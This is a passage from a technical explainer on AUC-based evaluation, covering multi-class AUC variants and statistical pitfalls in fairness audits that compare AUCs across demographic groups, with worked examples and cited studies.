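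Unlike M, which compares two classes at a time, the volume under the ROC surface measures how well all the classes are separated together. The simplest form uses one score and two thresholds: cases below the lower threshold go to A, cases between the two go to B, and cases above the upper one go to C. Each choice of thresholds gives three rates, the shares of A, B and C cases that are classified correctly. Plotting these rates on three axes produces a surface. The volume under it is the chance that, if we pick one random case from each class, the A case has the lowest score and the C case the highest.

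Three cases, one from each class, can come in six orders, and only one is correct, so a useless score has a volume of 1/6. With five classes, the chance level is 1/120. The three bell curves one standard deviation apart, for which M is 0.81, have a volume of about 0.54. A reader used to the AUC, where chance is 0.5, could think that score is nearly worthless. Giudici and colleagues add that nobody can draw the surface for more than three classes, and that the volume becomes harder to interpret as classes are added.

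*AUCμ* (Kleiman and Page, 2019) addresses a different problem, which is that M can be below 1 even when every decision is correct. For example, an A case might have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for classes A, B and C, and a B case 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Choosing the class with the highest probability is right for both cases, but the B case has the higher probability of A. Ranking the two cases by that probability therefore puts them in the wrong order, which lowers M.

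When the decision rule is to pick the class with the highest probability, AUC-mu instead ranks the members of two classes by the difference between the probabilities of those classes. The difference here is 0.10 for the A case and −0.05 for the B case, so the two are ranked correctly. Like M, AUC-mu averages over all pairs of classes and doesn't depend on class sizes. For the eight cases, AUC-mu is 0.958, higher than the M of 0.875, because the difference separates B from C perfectly.

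This is an improvement for models that pick the class with the highest probability. But AUC-mu is still an average over pairs of classes, so it can be high even if the model separates one pair badly. It also doesn't guarantee correct decisions, since it is also 1 for the model that assigned everybody to A.

Giudici and colleagues recently proposed a single curve for any number of classes. They average the one-versus-all curves with weights from a version of the Gini index for several variables. The weights come from each model's own predictions, so the same classes can have different weights for different models. Hand objected to the ordinary AUC for a similar reason.

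Some of the reported results also look wrong. The proposal defines the combined AUC as (G + 1)/2, where the index G lies between 0 and 1, so the combined AUC cannot be below 0.5. But the paper reports a combined AUC of 0.44 for one model that predicts credit ratings, even though the simple mean of that model's one-versus-all AUCs is 0.83. The paper also gives 1/9 as the AUC of random guessing with nine classes, but that is the accuracy expected by chance, not the AUC. Until these discrepancies are explained, M and the pairwise AUCs are safer to use.

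### Risk bands are not classes

The ordinary two-class AUC usually still applies when a score is cut into low, medium and high risk, because the classes are the outcomes, not the levels of the score. If a hospital predicts whether patients will have a stroke, the two classes are stroke and no stroke, however many risk bands it uses. There will be many ties, because patients in the same band have the same score.

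The ten invented cases in the two-class example had an AUC of 0.854. We can group their scores into three bands, with high scores at 0.65 or more, medium scores from 0.35 up to 0.65, and low scores below 0.35. The high band contains two positives and one negative, the medium band two of each, and the low band three negatives. Each positive in the high band beats five negatives and ties with one, and each positive in the medium band beats three and ties with two. Counting each tie as half, the total is 19 out of 24 pairs. The AUC falls to 0.792 because grouping the scores discards their order within each band.

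Predicting a company's credit rating, as in Giudici and colleagues' data on 1,803 companies, is a multi-class problem. The ratings have a natural order, which M and a one-versus-all average both ignore. They treat confusing the best rating with the worst as no more serious than confusing two neighbouring ratings. If the model produces a single creditworthiness score, a more suitable measure is the chance that, of two companies with different ratings, the one with the better rating has the higher score.

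One-versus-all AUCs are particularly misleading for a single score of this kind. Companies with a middling rating should score above the weaker ones and below the stronger ones. If there are as many weaker companies as stronger ones, even a score that ranks the classes perfectly has an AUC of 0.5 for the middle class against the rest.

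## Computing an AUC for each group and testing the gap

To check a score for unfairness, many auditors split the test data by group, compute the AUC within each group and report the difference between the highest and the lowest. Each within-group AUC uses only pairs in which the positive and the negative belong to the same group. If the AUC is 0.78 for men and 0.74 for women, the AUC gap is 0.04.

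*Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) recommended this measure to teams building software to improve mathematics results in low-income middle schools. The teams used many kinds of model, and Lee and colleagues wanted a common benchmark that did not require sharing student data. They took the measure from a study by Gardner, Yu and colleagues of what happens when one institution uses a student model trained at another. Using the measure assumes that the aim is to predict as accurately as possible for every group.

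### Why the gap appeals to auditors

Computing the gap doesn't require a threshold, so an auditor can do it before anyone has decided how to use the score. The method works for any number of groups, including combinations such as race and gender together. A difference in base rates alone does not change the gap.

*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) uses the AUC gap as its main fairness measure for these last reasons. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Of the patients aged 40 or under, 28.5% had it, compared with 45.6% of those over 60. A sound model will flag a larger share of older patients, so comparing the shares flagged would show a difference even if the model worked equally well at every age.

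Computing a separate AUC for each group also exposes failures that the overall AUC would hide. Suppose group A has 200 positives and 800 negatives, and group B has 20 positives and 80 negatives. Only 1,600 of the 193,600 positive–negative pairs in the combined data lie inside group B. If the AUC for those pairs fell from 0.75 to 0.5, this alone would lower the overall AUC by about 0.002.

Software makes the audit easy to run. *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature*, an example page for the Python fairness library Fairlearn, reports the AUC of hospital readmission predictions for patients with diabetes in six categories of race. The AUC ranges from 0.619 for Caucasian patients to 0.733 for Asian patients. The page gives no group sizes or confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.114 gap is due to chance.

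### What justifies a tolerance?

Auditors often pass a model if the gap stays below a fixed tolerance. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, tested a model on 62,285 admissions to a Boston hospital. Adisa planned to adjust the model if AUCs differed by more than 0.05 between groups, or if the shares of missed readmissions differed by more than 0.10. The largest AUC gap was 0.030, between patients on Medicaid (0.678) and those with "other" insurance (0.708), so the model passed. Adisa gives no reason for choosing 0.05.

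Other researchers judge the gap by eye. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, cite one study that called a model "somewhat" better for Hispanic students because its AUC was 0.81 for them and 0.80 for white students. Another study found no particular bias against any group when the largest gap was 0.033.

Ideally, the tolerance for a gap would be based on the harm the gap does, but an AUC gap of a given size does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm. A gap of 0.05 means the score misorders five more pairs in every hundred in one group than in the other. The resulting harm depends on the threshold and on how serious each type of error is. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) argues that practitioners and policymakers have to help decide how large a difference matters in each setting.

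Franco and colleagues point out that retraining may shrink the gap by making the score worse for the group it served best. They therefore count a change as favourable only if the gap falls and the overall AUC drops by no more than 0.02. Several of the models with the smallest gaps failed this test. Franco and colleagues call the 0.02 margin a convention rather than a validated clinical threshold. They say they chose it to be no smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but on the chest X-rays the standard deviation between runs was about 0.03.

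Some rules compare each group with the whole population instead. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that flags any group whose AUC is below the overall AUC by more than a preset tolerance. This comparison can mislead because the overall AUC also includes pairs of people from different groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 20% and 80%, and the score gives everyone their group's base rate. The AUC is 0.5 within each group but 0.80 overall, so the system would flag both groups as worse served than the whole population.

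### Testing the gap between two groups

Suppose the AUC is 0.75 in group A and 0.70 in group B. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of 0.021 and 0.071. Because the groups contain different people, the variances add up:

SE of the gap = √(0.021² + 0.071²) = 0.074.

The 95% interval is 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.074, or about −0.09 to 0.19. The score may rank people in group B much worse than people in group A, equally well, or somewhat better, so these data don't show whether the true AUCs differ. If the true AUCs were equal, samples of this size would still produce a gap of at least 0.05 in either direction about half the time.

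Group B contributes 92% of the variance, so collecting more data on group A would hardly narrow the interval. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 500 positives and 2,000 negatives from group B, 25 times as many as the audit has.

To show that a gap is within a tolerance of 0.05, an auditor needs the whole interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. Adisa reports an interval for the overall AUC but none for the groups. If about 18% of each group returned to hospital, as in the full test set, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives these approximate intervals:

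| Comparison | AUC gap | 95% interval | Is the gap within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.001 | −0.011 to 0.013 | Yes |
| Medicaid and "other" insurance | 0.030 | −0.007 to 0.067 | Unresolved |

The true intervals are probably wider, because some patients had several admissions. The model's pass for gender is therefore justified, but the insurance result is consistent with either no gap or a gap above the tolerance.

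A verdict near the threshold can also change for other reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models with different numerical settings, such as lower precision, and checked whether gaps in error rates and selection rates stayed within 0.05. Under one set of changes, the verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases whose interval contained 0.05, and in none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

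Choi and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a p-value, because readers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of fairness. In their example, a model predicts which university students will graduate. The AUC is 0.722 for women and 0.690 for men, and the bootstrap interval for the difference of 0.032 runs from −0.004 to 0.069. This interval is probably too narrow, because each bootstrap sample drew on all 3,630 students, including those used to train the model. Hanley and McNeil's formula, applied only to the 30% of students set aside for testing (about 1,090), gives an interval from about −0.03 to 0.10.

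### The gap grows with the number of groups

An AUC gap computed as the highest value minus the lowest can't be negative, so when the groups' true AUCs are equal, chance can only push the measured gap above zero. The highest measured AUC is usually an overestimate, and the lowest is usually an underestimate. Comparing more groups makes extreme values more likely, and splitting the same data into more groups also makes each AUC noisier.

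The table shows both effects for a test set of 1,000 positives and 4,000 negatives. The true AUC is 0.75 in every group, and all groups are the same size. The last column assumes that sampling errors follow a bell curve.

| Number of groups | Positives and negatives per group | SE of each AUC | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 and 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 200 and 800 | 0.021 | 0.05 |
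| 10 | 100 and 400 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 50 and 200 | 0.042 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 20 and 80 | 0.067 | 0.30 |

A score that works equally well for every group would break a 0.05 tolerance nearly half the time with five groups and almost always with 20.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same inflation in six common summaries of group differences, including the highest value minus the lowest. They simulated proportions such as accuracy, not AUCs, and divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups. Every summary was too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats languages less equally than age groups only because the data contain more languages than age groups.

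An ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. The observed group values already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds more. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups the same true performance. Over 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value, zero.

Their remedy starts by subtracting the variance that noise would produce:

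corrected variance = variance of the group values − average squared standard error.

For groups A and B, the variance of the two AUCs is 0.00125 and the average squared standard error is 0.0027. The corrected variance is negative, which Lum and colleagues would report as zero. The two AUCs differ by less than we would expect from sampling error alone. Bootstrap intervals need a second correction for the noise that resampling adds. Lum and colleagues derived that correction for proportions, so anyone working with AUCs would have to derive the equivalent.

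Testing many groups separately raises the chance of a false positive. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no true differences exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a sensible procedure. It compares each group with all the remaining patients, so that nobody appears on both sides, and uses DeLong's method for independent samples. It then applies a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This correction makes real differences in small groups even harder to detect.

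### Small groups and combinations of groups

Combining characteristics quickly produces tiny groups. Choi and colleagues note that some studies of student models include any group with at least 10 members. In a group of 10 with one positive, the AUC depends only on where that person ranks among the other nine.

Choi and colleagues simulated such a group beside 990 other people, giving both groups a true AUC of 0.6 and a base rate of 10%. The middle 90% of the differences in AUC ran from −0.56 to 0.40. With a true AUC of 0.9, they ran from −0.34 to 0.12. The second range is lopsided, as it usually is when the true AUC is close to 1. So a score that works equally well for everyone can appear to work much worse for a very small group.

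The usual confidence intervals are also unreliable for very small groups. In simulations from *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), the actual coverage of intervals based on the normal distribution often differed from their stated coverage, though the two were closer once each group had about 200 cases.

An auditor should list small groups as unresolved, because leaving them out would hide any harm to them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends this after a test that used a measure other than AUC. The researchers planted the same disparity in groups of different sizes, and their method confirmed it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and 95% when it had 120. Collecting more data or pooling similar groups can help. If people suspect harm in a group too small to test, the paper advises looking at other evidence,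 such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

### How many cases an audit needs

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied when fairness audits of medical risk models fail. They built artificial data for 16 diseases, so they knew which disparities were real. They compared patients by 15 characteristics, such as income, insurance and race.

Their sample-size figures are for the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap at a threshold. They estimate that detecting a true gap of 0.05 with 80% probability takes about 8,000 people per group. Their table gives a probability of 73% at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, so the number needed is closer to 9,500. None of their 78 groups had even 8,000 members. The median group had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

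The size of a gap did not reliably indicate whether it was statistically significant. Age groups differed in AUC by 0.113 on average, but the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, while smaller differences of 0.095 by disability were significant for all 16. The smallest age group had only about 30 positives, so the audit could reliably detect an age gap only if it was at least 0.33. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of positives in the smallest group and the smallest detectable gap beside every result.

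The researchers treat AUC gaps as descriptive and do not test them. For diabetes, the AUC gap between the sexes averaged 0.023, although they had not introduced any disparity by sex.

An audit has an 80% chance of detecting an AUC gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.21 for groups A and B. To have the same chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05, between AUCs of 0.75 and 0.70, it would need about 600 positives and 2,400 negatives in each group. With group A fixed at 200 positives and 800 negatives, no amount of data on group B would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

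### Comparing whole curves with ABROCA

Two groups can have the same AUC and different ROC curves. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced ABROCA, the absolute area between two groups' curves, to pick up such differences:

ABROCA = ∫ |TPR_A(f) − TPR_B(f)| df, for f from 0 to 1,

where TPR_A(f) is group A's TPR when its FPR is f.

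Suppose the two crossing curves, each with an AUC of 0.75, belong to two groups. The first curve lies above the second for FPRs below one third, and the area between them there is 0.083. The second curve lies above the first for the remaining FPRs, and the area between them is again 0.083. The AUC gap is the difference between the two areas, which is zero, while ABROCA is their sum, 0.167. If two curves do not cross, ABROCA equals the AUC gap.

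ABROCA compares the groups' TPRs at equal FPRs, but the groups may need different thresholds to reach the same FPR. So even when ABROCA is zero, a shared threshold may give the groups different TPRs or FPRs.

Chance inflates ABROCA more than the AUC gap, because when the curves cross at random, the areas on either side of the crossing add up instead of cancelling. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups with a true AUC of 0.8 and no difference between their curves. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 97.5% of the values were above roughly 0.03, so an auditor who didn't account for chance would nearly always see a difference. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome was rare.

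Borchers later found that ABROCA fits none of the standard distributions he tried, and proposed a randomisation test:

1. Compute ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the test cases and compute it again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled values that exceed the real one.

Shuffling assumes the groups are interchangeable in every respect, including their base rates and typical scores. Real groups rarely are, so the p-value is only approximate for testing whether the curves match.

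The test also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between the groups, Borchers found that the test reached 80% power only when the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 cases. When 90% of cases belonged to one group or one outcome, power was low even with 2,000 cases and a difference of 0.1. Test sets in research on university students rarely exceed 2,000 cases, so many findings of "no bias" in this field may only reflect a lack of data.

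*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. It shuffled and resampled whole students instead of single answers, and corrected for 44 tests. On a mathematics platform with 3.1 million test predictions, enough to detect small differences, the AUC was 0.018 to 0.023 lower for students eligible for free school meals, a common sign of poverty in Britain. ABROCA had the same values, so the curves hardly crossed, and no shuffle produced a value as large. All four models would have passed a 0.05 tolerance despite strong evidence of a real gap.

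Their second data set, from the Open University, has only 7 or 8 predictions per student. On this data, one model's ABROCA for students from deprived areas was 0.004, with a bootstrap interval from 0.005 to 0.016. The interval excludes the estimate because resampling raises ABROCA, so Dang and colleagues rely on the shuffling test, which gave a p-value of 0.87.

On the mathematics platform, they call the model with the largest gap the most biased. It also had the highest overall AUC, 0.807, compared with 0.757 to 0.765 for the others. It therefore probably ranked the poorer students' answers better than the other models did, and everyone else's answers better by an even wider margin.

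### What the group AUCs measure

Even a precisely estimated gap shows only how much better the score ranks people within one group than within another, not why. Adisa attributes the insurance gap to differences between payers rather than to bias in the algorithm, but the AUCs cannot show which explanation is correct.

Group AUCs also don't show how a decision-maker treats one group relative to another. Groups A and B together have 193,600 pairs of one positive and one negative. In 32,000 of these, the positive and the negative come from different groups, and neither group's AUC uses those pairs.

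## Why an accurate model can have unequal group AUCs

A score can state everyone's risk correctly and still have a large AUC gap. Suppose half the people in group A have a 10% risk of the outcome and the other half have a 90% risk. In group B, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. "Risk" here means the share of people with the same recorded information who turn out positive. If the score gives each person exactly that risk, 100 people from each group look like this:

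| Group | Score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| A | 0.1 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |

Each group has 50 positives and 50 negatives, which make 2,500 pairs. In group A, 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs are in the right order, 450 are tied and 25 are in the wrong order. The AUC is (2,025 + 225)/2,500 = 0.90. In group B, 900 pairs are in the right order, 1,200 are tied and 400 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is (900 + 600)/2,500 = 0.60.

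The score is calibrated in both groups, and both have a base rate of 50%. The AUC gap of 0.30 comes entirely from case mix, which is how a group's members are spread over low, middling and high true risk. The recorded information nearly determines the outcome for people in group A, but predicts it not much better than chance for people in group B.

For any score that states true risks, the AUC depends only on the base rate b and on D, the average difference in risk between two people drawn at random from the group:

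AUC = ½ + D / (4b(1 − b)).

If two people have risks r and s, where r is higher, the chance that only the higher-risk person turns out positive is r(1 − s), and the chance that only the lower-risk person does is s(1 − r). These chances differ by r − s. So among all pairs of people, the share in the right order exceeds the share in the wrong order by D, the average difference in risk. A share 2b(1 − b) of all pairs contains one positive and one negative, so the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, equals D/(2b(1 − b)). In group A, two random people have the same risk half the time and otherwise differ by 0.8, so D is 0.4. In group B, D is 0.1. The formula again gives AUCs of 0.90 and 0.60.

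No other model with the same information can do better in group B. As *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* explains, ranking people by their true risk gives the highest possible TPR at every FPR, and therefore the largest possible AUC. The information about group B separates only two kinds of people, so the best ranking puts the half with 60% risk first, which gives an AUC of 0.60. A model with this information can close the gap only by ranking group A less accurately.

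### Four ways groups can differ

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out what the best possible model would do in four simple cases where groups differ. They assumed that the aim was to predict accurately for every group and, in the main analysis, that the data represented the population. The four cases can also occur in combination.

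Under covariate shift, the distribution of features differs between groups, but people with the same features have the same risk in either group. For example, one group may contain more smokers, while smokers of the same age have the same chance of a heart attack in both. The best model for the whole population is then also the best for each group, and knowing someone's group doesn't improve its predictions. The model is calibrated in each group, but its TPR and FPR can differ between them. Groups A and B are an example.

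Under outcome shift, the groups have the same distribution of features, but people with the same features have different risks depending on their group because of an unrecorded factor. For example, two groups of workers might have the same ages and blood pressures, but only one group breathes harmful dust. A model that ignores group membership will predict a risk between the two true ones, which is too low for the exposed workers and too high for the others. Adding group membership corrects the predicted risks, though the model may still rank people more accurately within one group than the other.

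Label shift means that the outcome is more common in one group, but positives have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do negatives. For example, an infection might be more common in one town than another but cause the same symptoms in both. A model that ignores the town will have the same TPR and FPR in both towns at every threshold, but its predicted risks will be wrong in each. The best model that uses the town is calibrated in both, but its TPR and FPR at a shared threshold differ between them.

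Under presentation shift, the outcome is equally common in both groups, but its signs differ. Suppose heart attacks occur without chest pain more often in one group than in the other. The best model needs group membership as an input, and it may still detect heart attacks better in the group with clearer symptoms.

In each of these cases, the best possible model can still perform unequally across groups on some measures, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

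### Base rates alone cannot produce a gap

Different base rates alone cannot cause a gap in AUC between groups if the model does not use group membership. When groups differ only in base rate, as under label shift, positives have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do negatives. The model therefore gives each class the same distribution of scores in both groups, so the ROC curves coincide and the AUCs are equal, whether the model is good or bad. If the AUCs of such a model differ by more than chance can explain, the groups must differ in more than their base rates.

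Pfohl and colleagues state their formal results for measures that are averages over individuals, such as accuracy, whereas the AUC compares pairs. The argument above still applies to the AUC because it fixes the whole distribution of scores in each class, which determines the AUC. For the AUC, the argument also extends to the best possible model that uses group membership. Such a model adjusts for the base rate by multiplying everyone's odds in a group by the same factor, which leaves the order within the group unchanged. An imperfect model that uses group membership may rank people by different rules in each group, so its AUCs can differ.

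*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses a similar argument. A model for detecting enlarged hearts had AUCs from 0.67 to 0.89 in patient groups that the researchers found by searching the data, and they concluded that base rates alone could not explain the disparities. But only one group's AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining patients, by 0.188, so chance could still explain the other groups' differences.

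### The simulations and the census data

To check their analysis, Pfohl and colleagues simulated 70,000 people for each case, with two groups and a single feature. They trained models on 50,000 people and tested them on the other 20,000. They compared a model that ignored group membership, a model that used it as a feature, and separate models for the two groups.

They plot the AUCs and describe them as following the same pattern as their main measure, log loss, which penalises wrongly stated risks. Their settings also determine the AUCs of the best possible model that knows the group (calculated here from those settings):

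| Case | Base rates of the two groups | Best possible AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 28% and 50% | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Outcome shift | 41% and 67% | 0.69 and 0.81 |
| Label shift | 10% and 50% | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Presentation shift | 50% and 50% | 0.76 and 0.92 |

The first row shows that covariate shift does not always produce an AUC gap. The feature has a different average in each group but the same spread, so it separates people about equally well in both groups. In the last row, the base rates are equal and the AUC gap is 0.16.

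Adding group membership generally improved the trained models' predictions in every case except covariate shift, where in theory it should not help. It also made little difference when the feature alone was almost enough to identify the group. The AUC never fell, but the TPR often rose while the specificity fell, or the reverse.

Pfohl and colleagues then used US Census Bureau survey data on people in California, divided into six groups by race and ethnicity. One task was to predict which of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year, with base rates ranging from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for white people. The other was to predict which of about 730,000 low-income people had public health insurance, with base rates ranging from 29% for Asian people to 51% for Black people.

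For income, knowing someone's group improved predictions only slightly, and differences in the recorded features explained more of the performance gaps. For health insurance, knowing someone's group improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the recorded features generally did not explain the gaps. So the income task looks more like covariate shift, though nobody knows the true causal structure of either task. The same six groups can have gaps for different reasons in the two tasks.

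### Diagnosis and prognosis

Doctors meet the same problem when they move a model to a clinic with different patients. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that how this change affects the model's performance depends on whether the model predicts an outcome from its causes or from its effects.

Prognosis usually relies on causes, as when a doctor uses age and cholesterol to predict a heart attack. Patients at a specialist clinic differ in age and cholesterol from patients elsewhere, but a given combination may carry the same risk in both places. A perfectly calibrated model then stays calibrated, but its AUC usually changes. Diagnosis usually relies on effects, such as symptoms. If the disease is more common at the clinic but causes the same symptoms, the AUC stays the same and the calibration changes. The first case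 is covariate shift and the second is label shift, here between clinics rather than groups.

Van Amsterdam simulated both kinds of model in three settings. The best possible AUCs, calculated here from the published settings, are:

| Setting | Prognosis: base rate | Prognosis: AUC | Diagnosis: base rate | Diagnosis: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 0.70 | 20% | 0.76 |
| General practice | 33% | 0.65 | 33% | 0.76 |
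| Hospital | 33% | 0.61 | 50% | 0.76 |

The paper describes the hospital as having the highest base rate, but its settings for prognosis give the hospital and the general practice the same base rate. The AUC is still lower at the hospital because the patients' risks are closer together there. Van Amsterdam interprets a drop in AUC as a sign that more patients have risks near 50%. This is only a rough guide, since a group in which everyone has a 5% risk has an AUC of 0.5.

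Some evidence from real models fits the theory. Van Amsterdam examined 1,170 studies that retested 342 models of heart and circulatory disease on new patients, and measured the change in each AUC as a fraction of its original distance from 0.5. These changes varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the studies, covering 11 models, tested diagnostic models.

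The division is also less clear in practice than in theory. Many diagnostic models include causes of the disease, such as age, and Murad and colleagues found that sensitivity and specificity vary with the base rate.

The theory suggests that fairness auditors should expect an AUC gap in a prognostic score and treat unequal calibration as the stronger warning of a fault. In intensive-care data, Flores and colleagues found that a standard score for predicting deaths in hospital had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients. But its predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients, so an auditor who compared only the AUCs would have worried about the white patients instead.

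Calibration can also give reason to doubt that case mix explains the whole difference in AUC. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports an AUC that falls from 0.928 to 0.868 across age bands, while the share of positives rises from 27% to 60%. The researchers call this consistent with case mix but not proof of it. The average difference between stated and observed risk also rises, from 0.096 in the youngest band to 0.173 in the oldest. A change in case mix would leave a perfectly calibrated prognostic model calibrated, so something else may be wrong. But this model was already miscalibrated for the youngest patients, so case mix could still explain the rise if older patients have more of the features that the model handles badly.

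### Faults that produce the same AUC

An AUC of 0.60 in group B does not prove that its members have middling risks. Suppose instead that they are just like group A, with half at a 10% risk and half at a 90% risk. Any of the following faults would also bring the measured AUC down to 0.60:

| Fault | What goes wrong in group B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor measurement | The test that should separate the two halves puts 3 in 8 people in the wrong half | A better test |
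| Too little training data | The test works, but the model has learned so little about the group that it puts 3 in 8 people in the wrong half | More data or a better model |
| Unreliable labels | The score is right, but staff record 3 in 8 outcomes wrongly | Corrected labels |

With the poor test, someone whose result is "high" has a risk of 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.6. A well-trained model would therefore give that person a score of 0.6, and its scores for group B would be the same as in the opening example. If instead the labels are unreliable, the score's real AUC is still 0.90, and only the audit's estimate of it is wrong.

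*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a model may perform worse for one group. The model may be less accurate than it could be with the available data, or that group's data may limit how accurate any model can be. The paper discusses a study of chest X-rays by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which models did better for each sex when the training data contained more patients of that sex, so part of the gap was due to training. But for two conditions, a collapsed lung and thickening of the lung's lining, models trained only on women still did worse for women than for men. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue obscures part of the image, a problem that more X-rays of the same kind would not fix.

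The data may also omit an important cause of the outcome. Hormone levels fluctuate more in women than in men, so a model without hormone measurements may diagnose some conditions less accurately in women. Whether to call this a fault depends on whether we are judging the people who trained the model or the people who chose what to measure. The model may be the best anyone could train on those data, but different measurements could have made a better one possible.

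Small groups do not always have low AUCs. Roller, Hahn and colleagues, in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care:

| Patients | Share of the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 0.89 |
| Black | 9% | 0.86 |
| Hispanic | 3% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 2% | 0.91 |

The model performed significantly better for white patients than for Black patients, but its performance for the other two groups did not differ significantly from its performance for white patients. A shortage of training data could still have contributed to the result for Black patients, but a group's size does not determine its AUC.

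Labels can be unreliable. In a second task, Roller and colleagues predicted how urgently emergency patients needed care, and a manual check showed that about 30% of the recorded categories were wrong. If the same share of group A's labels were wrong at random, its measured AUC would fall from 0.90 to 0.66.

Biased labels are worse than randomly wrong ones because the model learns the bias. Petersen and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past health-care costs as a stand-in for patients' needs. People with poor access to care had lower costs than equally ill people with good access, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. If the test data have the same bias, the AUC for people with poor access can still look good.

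### How to tell the causes apart

One check is to train a separate model for each group, or to add group membership as a feature. If this raises a group's AUC on new data, the shared model was not fully using the information about that group. If it does not, the result is less clear, because a separate model has fewer cases to learn from. Both versions are worth trying. In the census data, a separate model fixed the miscalibration for the smallest group (about 8,900 people), but adding race and ethnicity to the income model did not.

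A learning curve shows whether more data from a group would raise its AUC. You train the model several times with increasing numbers of people from the group and plot the group's AUC each time. If the AUC is still rising at the end, the group probably has too little data. A flat curve suggests that the features, the labels or the type of model limits the AUC.

The extra data also have to be relevant. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added intensive-care records from other hospitals to the training data. The change in a group's AUC was not significantly related to the number of people added from that group or to how similar the new source was. At one hospital, every addition raised the overall AUC but significantly lowered performance for Black patients.

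Reweighting the test data to a common case mix shows how much of a gap case mix can explain. The opening example is unsuitable, because nobody in group A has the same risk as anyone in group B. Take two other groups, C and D, with 100 people each and a score that states true risks:

| Group | People scored 0.1 | People scored 0.5 | People scored 0.9 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.884 |
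| D | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.644 |

Weighting each person in group C scored 0.1 or 0.9 by 1/4, and each person scored 0.5 by 4, gives group C the same case mix as group D. Group C's AUC then falls to 0.644, so case mix explains the whole gap. If the score were less accurate in group D, so that 30% of the people scored 0.1 and 70% of those scored 0.9 turned out positive, group D's AUC would be 0.572. Group C's reweighted AUC would still be 0.644, and case mix could not explain the remaining difference of 0.072.

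Pfohl and colleagues use a version that reweights the whole population to resemble each group in turn. This avoids the very large weights that arise when few people in one group resemble those in the other. They match people on features, outcomes or scores. Matching on scores, as in the example, tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

A similar check requires no second group. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes how to use only the model and the patients' features to calculate the AUC that the model should have if its predicted risks are correct. For group D, this expected AUC is 0.644, so an observed AUC of 0.572 would show that the score performs worse than it should.

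Comparing AUCs alone can miss such a shortfall. In simulations from *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, the new patients varied more in risk, which raised the AUC, but the model's predictors worked less well for them, which lowered it. The two effects offset each other, so a test based on the change in AUC wrongly indicated that the populations were alike.

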